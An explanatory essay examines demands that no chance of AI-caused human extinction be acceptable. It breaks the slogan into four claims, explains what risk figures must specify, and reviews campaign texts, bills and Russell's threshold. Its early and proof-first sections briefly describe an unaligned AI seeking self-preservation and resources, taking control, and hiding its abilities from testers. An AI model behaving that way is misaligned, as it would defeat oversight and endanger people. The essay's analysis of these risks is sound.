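# Calls for zero acceptable probability of AI-caused human extinction

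## What does it mean to say that no chance of AI-caused extinction is acceptable?

Some opponents of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say that no chance of it causing human extinction is acceptable, however small. Their demand is part of a wider argument about *extinction risk*, the probability that all humans die from a stated cause. That argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), put the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hardly anyone would call a 10% chance acceptable, but opinions start to diverge at one in a thousand or one in a million,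 where people who say that no chance is acceptable can mean different things by it.

The fear centres on *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The mathematician Olle Häggström summarises the case in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). Evolution is an imperfect designer, so human brains are probably well below the highest possible intelligence, and if thinking is information processing then silicon can do it too. A machine much better than people at seizing control of the world is therefore possible, and recent progress suggests it may not be far off. What it would do depends on its goals. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to keep itself running and acquire resources. If developers fail to align the machine's goals with human interests, the two may conflict,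 and humanity may lose. The lack of a robot body would offer little protection, since an AI with internet access could persuade people to act for it.

People differ widely on how far they take this argument. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues, by contrast, that killing everyone would be harder than it sounds. Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* asked the world to treat mitigating the risk as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, which is a much weaker demand than eliminating it.

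### What a figure for extinction risk has to state

"The risk is 10%" is an incomplete sentence. It lacks an event, a period and a point of comparison.

Much of the public argument uses *p(doom)*, an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparably bad outcome, but people mean different things by "doom". Hubinger's figure was for extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover a great deal short of extinction. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), warned of an irreversible loss of control in which "most people could die", which also falls short of extinction. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*,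 asks which outcomes count as similarly bad. This is a fair complaint, and it also applies to the slogan, because a ban on any chance of extinction, taken literally, would permit a gamble with the lives of nine people in ten, which presumably no campaigner would accept.

The period matters just as much. One in a thousand per year is roughly a hundred times worse than one in a thousand per century. A speaker can also give the risk per decision, such as per model release, or in total over all future years. The campaign group PauseAI notes in its *List of p(doom) values* that people often leave out the time horizon. Older industries are stricter about units. American aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) convert in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* to one per 114,155 years of continuous flying.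 A limit per release needs particular care because the risks from successive releases accumulate.

A figure may give an absolute level of risk or an increase over the *baseline risk*, the extinction risk humanity would face if nobody took the action in question. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes this distinction for deliberate misuse of AI, separating the harm that would happen anyway from the additional harm that AI enables. The natural part of the baseline looks small. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that no natural event has caused human extinction in the past 100 centuries, so one is unlikely to in the next century. The risk from human causes, such as war or engineered disease, is much harder to judge. The choice of baseline is also open to abuse. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and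 colleagues (2026) found AI developers comparing their models with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last one, the total risk can rise a lot without any single increase looking alarming.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* specifies the event, cause, date and pace of AI progress for its forecasts. In May and June 2026, its researchers surveyed a panel about an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They asked separately about AI-related catastrophes and catastrophes from any cause, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% under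 rapid progress. None of these figures is an estimate of extinction risk.

All estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction are also opinions. An insurer can count past house fires, but there are no past human extinctions to count. The critical forum post *red teaming existential risk from ai* emphasizes that the base rate is zero, though this proves little by itself, since only a surviving species can compute a base rate. An extinction probability therefore expresses a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given the arguments and evidence they have seen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for arriving at one.

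Surveys show that such beliefs are not firmly held. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. When 1,321 of them were asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A second group was asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI. That event is narrower, so its probability should be no higher, but the median was 10%. A third group, asked about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzes the first group's answers and finds that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Laypeople are even more easily swayed by wording and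 context. In a related study cited by Grace et al., college graduates' estimates changed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and people who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave much lower numbers.

The figures still have some value. People have to act on degrees of belief all the time, and a researcher's sincere estimate of a one-in-ten chance of disaster is informative. But nobody has a method that could distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from one in a billion, or either from zero.

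### Four claims behind one slogan

Anyone who calls a risk acceptable or unacceptable is applying an *acceptable-risk threshold*, the highest probability of a harm that a person or rule will allow. Häggström uses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that someone would accept; Aaronson's own was 2%. *Zero tolerance* sets the threshold at zero, which rules out any action with a nonzero probability of causing the harm. Campos and colleagues want thresholds for AI that combine probability, severity and a unit of time, and think regulators should set them through a democratic process. At the end of 2025, companies were far from having such thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no developer that stated its tolerance as severity times probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe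 harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear how likely such harm could be before the company would stop.

Three more terms are important in the dispute. *Residual risk* is what remains after every available precaution. A *de minimis risk* is one so small that a rule or decision-maker treats it as zero. Häggström offers a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> as a clear case, and guesses that anyone crossing a street has a higher chance of setting off a global catastrophe through some freak chain of events. The *burden of proof* determines whether the developer must produce evidence that the system is safe or the objector must produce evidence that it is dangerous.

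With these in hand, "no chance is acceptable" comes apart into at least four claims.

1. The probability that the AI causes extinction must be exactly zero (the exact-zero claim).
2. No one may knowingly raise humanity's total extinction risk (the no-increase claim).
3. The probability must be too small to matter (the negligible-risk claim).
4. The developer must prove safety before going ahead (the proof-first claim).

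It is easy to confuse these claims. The LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* originally asked in its title whether taking extinction risk is reasonable, and argued for drawing a line now. A commenter objected that paths to extinction already exist, so AI changes the risk rather than introducing it. The author agreed that the better question was about *increasing* the probability, and retitled the post. The argument had already allowed for AI that convincingly lowers the overall risk, which the exact-zero claim would never permit. Ziosi and colleagues describe similar rules in engineering. Under a European transport principle, a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art, and a broader practice accepts one risk if equal or greater reductions elsewhere make up for it.

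Suppose a company wants to release a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction and, for the sake of argument, that everyone agrees on that number.

The exact-zero claim rules out the release whatever the model's benefits, even if the probability of extinction were 10<sup>-30</sup>. This is the version that invites the objection that every action carries some risk, and proponents have several replies to it.

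Applying the no-increase claim also requires an estimate of how much the model reduces the risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose that without the model, humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance, or 1,000 in a million, of dying out this century from other causes. If the model helps doctors catch new epidemics early and so removes a hundredth of that risk, the other causes fall to 990 in a million, the model adds one, and the total drops to about 991, so the company may release it. If the model removes only half of one chance in a million, the total rises by half a chance in a million, and the company may not release it. The result also depends on an honest baseline. A company will pass this test easily if it compares its model with a rival's more dangerous one instead of with a world that has neither.

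Whether a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is negligible depends on the threshold. The model's risk is 20,000 times lower than Aaronson's threshold of 2%. Häggström multiplies the probability by eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses". He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is notoriously treacherous. Someone who trusted the calculation and wanted fewer than one expected death would need a probability below about one in eight billion. British nuclear regulation calls a risk of death below one in a million per plant-year "broadly acceptable", but that standard was written for power stations, where even a terrible accident would leave most of humanity alive.

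Under the proof-first claim, the evidence behind the agreed number matters, not the number itself. If one in a million is a guess by the company's own staff, the model should not be released. The same applies to a perfectly harmless model whose makers cannot show that it is harmless. If solid evidence supports the figure, release may be acceptable. Häggström places the burden of proof on developers, before deployment, and thinks they have so far failed to meet it, because no finite amount of testing covers every situation a model will encounter and a clever enough model could hide its abilities from the testers. However, the claim leaves "safe" undefined. If developers must prove that the risk is negligible, someone still has to decide how small a risk counts as negligible. If they must prove that it is zero, proof-first amounts to exact-zero, because no evidence will ever suffice.

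### Three ways to take the words

The four claims concern what the slogan would prohibit. There is also the matter of what a speaker is doing with it.

On the *rhetorical reading*, "no chance is acceptable" is a forceful way to say that present risk is far too high. Comparisons with aeroplanes usually make this point. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* asks whether the reader would board a test flight if the engineers saw a 14% chance of a crash, and Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing odds of one in ten for the next generation of aircraft. (PauseAI's 14% appears to be the average from a 2022 survey of AI researchers; by the 2023 round it had fallen to 9%.) A person can refuse both flights without having a view on whether a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable.

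On the *moral reading*, the statement means that imposing any extinction risk on humanity is wrong. Small probabilities do matter here, because imposing a smaller risk is still wrong.

On the *regulatory reading*, the slogan is a standard that a law or licence should apply. Whoever drafts the standard must specify which event it covers, over what period, against what baseline and on whose evidence, because an official will eventually have to use it to grant or refuse an application.

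## Who has made the demand, and in what words?

Since 2023, campaigners against advanced AI have published open letters, petitions, a protest manifesto and draft laws. Most of these texts would allow development to resume, usually once somebody has shown that the systems are safe. The clearest exception comes from Stop AI, a civil resistance group that proposes a permanent ban.

### The open letters of 2023

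The Future of Life Institute is a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause.

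Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and any system that followed them had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In criminal law that phrase sets a high standard that falls short of certainty. A footnote makes this standard less clear by citing, as legal precedent, a different test from the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under those principles, systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A person can be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a risk is one in a thousand without having settled whether that risk is reasonable. The letter also calls for confidence in a system to increase with "the magnitude of a system's potential effects". For a system that could kill everyone, this presumably means a great deal of confidence, but the letter gives no figure, and its main text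 never mentions extinction. The closest it comes is the question of whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter has 31,810 signatures, including that of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who signed on 29 March according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

The campaign texts first mentioned extinction two months later. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence call to make lowering the risk of AI-caused extinction "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, and the heads of three companies building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's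 leadership signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Bill Gates and the congressman Ted Lieu as signatories.

The chief executives could sign the statement because it contains no threshold, ban or condition that would require anyone to stop anything. A company can treat preventing extinction as a priority while training its next model, just as a government can treat preventing nuclear war as a priority while keeping its warheads. The organisers' aim was modest. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), their preamble said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might "open up discussion".

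### Bans with a way out, and one without

The campaign group PauseAI announced its first protest on 5 May 2023, outside OpenAI's offices. Its *FAQ* demands that governments forbid the development of stronger general-purpose systems "until we know how to build provably safe AI" and until such systems are under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would stay legal. The *FAQ* says that GPT-4 did not threaten humanity's existence and that most of its immediate successors probably would not either, but PauseAI worries that developers who keep going will eventually build one that does threaten it. To prevent this, the group mainly wants an international treaty that China would also sign.

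The FAQ does not define "provably", which could mean a mathematical proof that leaves no residual risk, or the kind of proof an engineer gives that a bridge will carry its expected load with a margin to spare. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, was more specific in an article he wrote with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, before Britain's AI safety summit in autumn 2023. They propose two requirements. To train and deploy a model at all, a developer would have to convince regulators that the model "will not risk" a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Before the developer could go beyond that red line, the technical problem of alignment would have to be "decisively solved", and society would have to settle how to combine humanity's conflicting values and how to limit unforeseen side effects. Taken literally,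 "will not risk" is a zero standard, but the developer only has to convince regulators, and evidence that leaves some doubt can convince them.

MIRI calls for an international halt. In a statement to a US Senate forum on AI in December 2023, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, predicted that humans will lose control if they develop smarter-than-human AI "with anything like our current technical understanding". This wording implies that development could resume once people understand much better how such systems work. Bourgon says that loss of control "will result", so he does not need to decide what to do about a one-in-a-million chance.

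In *Superintelligent AI*, the British campaign group ControlAI says governments must prevent superintelligence "from being created by anyone, anywhere", and it attaches no condition to this demand. It argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction wherever it is developed and that no method exists to contain it. The group directs its campaign mostly at legislators. By the latest count on its website, it has briefed more than 400 of them in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, as well as the British prime minister's office. More than 125 British lawmakers, including the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign.

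If "could cause" is enough to justify a worldwide ban, then so is any nonzero probability, and ControlAI's position is zero tolerance. Not all of its endorsers read it that way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by ControlAI, wants regulation that "reduces the risk to an acceptable level", which presupposes that such a level exists. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says that anyone who builds superintelligence would first need to ensure that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, says that "control must come first", which suggests that development could follow.

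Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than the other endorsers. He argues that humans cannot verify systems that rewrite their own code or predict minds more intelligent than their own, and that "we cannot control what lies beyond our comprehension". Without "hard limits, now" on AI that improves itself, he says, "we are engineering our own extinction". If control is impossible in principle, there will never be evidence of safety, and a temporary ban becomes permanent. But Yampolskiy is describing a disaster he expects, and he doesn't say in his endorsement what he would think of a risk that really was tiny.

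### Stop AI's proposal

Stop AI calls itself a non-violent civil resistance organisation and uses roadblocks and barricades at company entrances. Its proposal is undated, but it quotes an interview from November 2024 and mentions o3, a model OpenAI announced that December, so the group probably wrote it around the start of 2025. Its central demand is a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human in every domain. Stop AI thinks AGI would quickly become superintelligence.

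According to this argument, AI companies admit that AGI has a real chance of causing extinction, and no experiment can prove that an AGI will never want something that leads to extinction, presumably because any experiment ends and the guarantee has to hold forever. Some people want AGI to cure cancer or fix climate change, but on this view it makes no sense to build it for those benefits without proof of permanent safety, "so we should never build it".

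Stop AI's demand begins as the proof-first claim and ends as the exact-zero claim. The group places the burden of proof on the developer, sets the standard at "never", and then says in advance that nobody could meet it.

Stop AI wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models (those at least as capable as GPT-4), destroy the existing ones, and disband companies that do only this work. As a first step, governments would destroy every neural network trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic), roughly what GPT-4 needed. Stop AI then wants the threshold lowered by a factor of ten trillion, to 10<sup>12</sup>, because better algorithms will achieve more with less computing.

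That second number appears to rest on a mistake. Stop AI describes it as similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 at 80 teraFLOPS. But 80 teraFLOPS is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, while the cap limits the total number of operations. Watson would have reached the cap in about an eightieth of a second, and an ordinary laptop would reach it in a few seconds. The cap would cover nearly every neural network in practical use, including those that transcribe speech or read medical scans. Stop AI suggests phasing these systems out slowly to prevent infrastructure from collapsing, but adds that a swift phase-out would be better because collapse is better than extinction.

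A new federal agency would enforce all this. Its members could not profit from AI and would need enough expertise to judge new developments without a company's help, which are both fairly ordinary requirements. Stop AI says the most important requirement is that members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve", because it fears they would otherwise fail to ban AGI permanently. Members chosen for that belief would be unlikely to accept a solution if researchers found one.

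Stop AI also argues that if it is wrong and AGI does not arrive for five years, "that is fine", but if AGI is a year or two away and nobody acts, there is no turning back. By the same reasoning, it wants to bring 3.5% of Americans into active peaceful protest, a share taken from research on successful non-violent movements, and then turn to China and Russia. It promises to condemn any violence.

The group wants a ban because of mass unemployment, surveillance and fake pornography as well as extinction, and its proposal would prohibit all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. So even a perfect safety proof would probably not satisfy the group. Asked whether it wants to ban all AI, it answers "not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive".

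### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text than its pause letter. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* counted more than 2,000 signatories on the first day, and the institute's website later showed 134,015. They include Bengio, Hinton and Russell, but also Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the singer will.i.am, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

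Both conditions differ from a limit on probability. The first, scientific consensus, could be established by a survey, and it lets scientists decide how safe "safely" is. If nearly all of them agreed that a one-in-a-million risk was safe, the condition would be met. The second, public buy-in, concerns consent. A superintelligence that every scientist considered harmless would still be illegal if people did not want it, though none of the four claims behind the slogan would require banning it.

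Signatories described the demand in different ways. Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers think it might cause extinction. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher who supports the statement, implied a safety threshold when he explained it at an event with the US senator Bernie Sanders. According to the transcript published by Pekingnology, he said that there is so far no practical way to keep superintelligence "safe enough not to bring catastrophic risk".

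Others came closer to demanding zero. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". He presents this as the route to superintelligence, not as a reason to give it up. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the US National Security Council, said that such a technology "must not be unleashed" until its developers know that it cannot escape human control. Among religious leaders, the evangelical Johnnie Moore used the sharpest wording, calling the creation of superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Moore does not give a probability. He objects to machines "that nobody knows how to control", so his objection might lapse if somebody learned how. Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, objected only to racing ahead without "clear and morally informed parameters".

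The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, restated the 5% figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, since the other 95% presumably include people with no opinion and people who would welcome superintelligence under regulation. The 64% figure is better evidence, and it shows support for a conditional ban.

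### Bills and a resignation in 2026

The demand reached the US Congress in 2026, mainly through Sanders. On 25 March he introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill's title does not specify how safe AI must be once that legislation passes.

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a stronger proposal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, with no provision for lifting it, and a pause on less powerful but still advanced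 AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The United States would also seek agreements to extend the superintelligence ban to the rest of the world. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Sanders wants to prohibit "systems that humanity cannot fully control". Nobody has full control of a power station or an army, so an official who took "fully" literally would be applying something close to exact-zero. A system that humanity did fully control would seem to fall outside Sanders's objection, but the bill would still ban it if it were intelligent enough. The permanent ban depends on a system's capability, whatever the chance that the system would kill anyone. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*,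 defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas the Future of Life Institute's definition requires a system to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under the summary's looser wording, companies and officials could argue about whether some models already on sale in 2026 were illegal.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, five days after the announcement, so his resignation did not prompt the bill, but it gave the bill a far larger audience. He announced it in seven posts on X, the first of which had 169 million views within a week, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He did not demand zero risk in them. He wrote that a solution might require costly steps such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched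 from a private company's Slack". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) similarly reports that Coxon thinks the laboratories' safety work is real but inadequate under competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". A day earlier, Amodei had written that slowing the pace "does not mean halting model training".

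Campaigners used the resignation at once. Three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the first post within 15 minutes, and the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the post. Sceptics saw coordination, but as paddo points out, this timing is typical of a press embargo, and it has no bearing on whether Coxon was right. A better reason for caution about Coxon as a witness is that Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, not on safety. The backing of colleagues who did work on safety carries more weight. Common Dreams reported that one of them, Samuel Marks, said developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

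Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, remarked that most "tech geeks" don't resign because their product could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the posts "scary as hell". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the posts with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one safety bill. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that even the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. But attention did not always turn into support. Irreplaceable's online petition *Does This AI Researcher’s Warning Worry You?*, built around an unnamed Anthropic researcher's warning, had 122 signatures on 22 September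 against a goal of 5,000.

The argument that spread that month was about large probabilities. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, complains that some of the most extreme views of AI risk, "moderate probabilities of mass extinction", were the ones that reached the public, partly because fear sells. Millions of people heard that the risk might be one in ten, but hardly anyone was asking them to reject a risk of one in a billion.

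Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September with endorsements from employees of the companies it would restrain. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". This refusal to gamble at all sounds more like the moral reading of the slogan than any other endorsement does. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, supported the ban for a different reason. Scholz considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course and thinks a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of calling for a permanent one. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

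### How many of them demand zero?

Of the ten texts in the table below, only Stop AI's demands literal zero. ControlAI's text and the Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence without any condition for lifting the ban, but their sponsors do not say whether a small enough risk would change their minds. Three texts make resumption depend on proof of safety or something like it. PauseAI states this condition explicitly, the pause letter requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Bourgon only implies the condition. The superintelligence statement requires consensus and public consent, and the Center for AI Safety asks that reducing the risk be a priority. The data centre bill and Coxon's posts propose a stop without specifying how safe AI must become.

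None of the ten relies on the no-increase claim, which would require comparing the risk from AI with the risks that humanity faces anyway. The negligible-risk claim appears only in the pause letter's footnote and in Russell's phrase "acceptable level". None of the individuals quoted here, including Yampolskiy, Sanders and Moore, says outright that every nonzero chance is too high.

| Text | Date | What it asks for | Condition for resuming | Nearest claim |
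|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | March 2023 | Six-month pause on training beyond GPT-4 | Protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Proof-first |
| Center for AI Safety, one-sentence statement | May 2023 | Global priority for reducing extinction risk | Not applicable, since nothing stops | None |
| PauseAI | From 2023 | Ban on more powerful general AI | Provable safety and democratic control | Proof-first |
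| Bourgon, for MIRI | December 2023 | International halt (MIRI's position) | Much better technical understanding (implied) | Proof-first |
| ControlAI | From 2024 | No superintelligence by anyone, anywhere | None stated | Exact-zero if taken literally; proof-first for several endorsers |
| Stop AI | About 2025 | Permanent ban on AGI and destruction of existing general-purpose models | None possible | Exact-zero |
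| Hardin, superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Prohibition on superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | Proof-first, plus consent |
| U.S. Senate, data centre bill | March 2026 | Moratorium on new data centres | A law that safeguards the public | None |
| Coxon's posts | September 2026 | Possibly a temporary ban on improving capabilities | None stated | None |
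| Sanders and Casar, superintelligence bill | September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on other advanced AI | None for superintelligence; federal rules and model review for the rest | Unconditional ban by capability; proof-first for the rest |

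## Is "zero" meant literally?

"Zero" is usually not meant literally. Most people who have named a maximum acceptable chance of AI-caused catastrophe give figures between about one in three and one in a billion per year. Campaigners' favourite comparisons also support this reading, because nearly all of them concern risks of one in a hundred or more.

### Aeroplanes, revolvers and a taxi

PauseAI describes an imaginary test flight with a 14% chance of crashing, which was the average answer in a survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 5%, which is probably a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, because a few very worried researchers can pull an average up. The difference hardly matters to a passenger, since nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing either. But the comparison stops working at one in a billion, because airline passengers already accept a small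 chance of dying and most of them would board that plane.

One objection to the aeroplane comparison is that an engineer's 14% would come from tests, while an AI researcher's 14% is a guess. Axios says that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. This objection doesn't help the developers much, since an airline would also ground a plane whose engineers were that unsure about it. Axios adds that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The drug is the weak example, because patients who will otherwise die sometimes accept treatments that dangerous. What people tolerate therefore depends on what happens if they refuse.

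At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). One bullet in six chambers gives a risk of about 17%, which falls within Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for AI-caused extinction. With a billion chambers, the game would be safer than driving to work. But part of Russell's complaint would still apply, because the companies have not asked the people they are putting at risk. This objection about consent belongs to the moral reading of the slogan.

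Häggström imagines you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You of course say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which had not yet come out when he wrote. He finds three differences: nobody knows the probability in Altman's case, the stakes are vastly larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people at risk. He thinks all three call for more restraint from Altman.

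I would put it less strongly for the stakes, which are larger on both sides.

 

Häggström concedes that five minutes is trivial next to the good GPT-5 might do. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death, many people would tell the driver to jump. A supporter of a pause can fairly answer that the bridge will come down again, and that the benefits of AI will still be available after a delay. The taxi analogy is therefore a good argument for waiting but a poor one for a permanent ban, which is more like a bridge that never comes down.

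If the driver's manoeuvre carried a risk of only 10<sup>-30</sup>, Häggström would not object.

Only one of the popular comparisons bears on very small risks. In Whitworth's (2025) interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell likened a future with superintelligence to the whole world boarding a plane that takes off and never lands. On an endless flight, even a tiny hourly risk deserves attention. He said the plane has to work perfectly for ever without a test, and that people can't board it unless they are "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". Taken literally, that is a demand for zero risk, but he also gave a number in the same interview.

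### Russell's one in 100 million

Russell told Whitworth that the limit for extinction should be stricter than the one for nuclear meltdowns. If society tolerates a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million, he reasoned, it should tolerate a yearly extinction risk of only one in 100 million to one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

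Russell's step from a meltdown limit to an extinction limit is a judgement, and a surprisingly lenient one. He makes the limit 10 to 100 times stricter, but extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown. If a meltdown eventually kills 10,000 people, a limit of one in ten million per year allows an average of a thousandth of a death per year. With eight billion people at risk, the extinction limit would have to be about one in eight trillion per year to keep the same average. Russell's range allows between 8 and 80 expected deaths per year.

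His conclusion also needs a figure for the present risk, which he did not give. His multiples are correct if that risk is about one in a thousand per year, or roughly 10% over a century. Whitworth lists estimates from technology executives of 10% to 25%, without a time period. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% per year, which would make AI one million to ten million times too dangerous. The choice of time period changes the multiple a great deal, but AI would be too dangerous under any of these estimates.

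Russell gave the figure at least three times in December 2025, for varying reasons. On 2 December he gave pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". In an episode of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* released two days later, he again asked for less than one in 100 million per year and compared AI with the nuclear industry, according to Shortform's summary, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). He extended the range to one in a billion only in the Whitworth interview.

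The asteroid argument is weaker than the nuclear one because estimates of asteroid risk vary so much. One participant in an online debate about pausing AI put the annual chance of extinction from asteroids and comets at about two in 100 trillion. If that were right, Russell's limit would be several hundred thousand times higher than the background risk he wants to match. The judge in Musk's case ruled that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe scenarios on the stand, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*.

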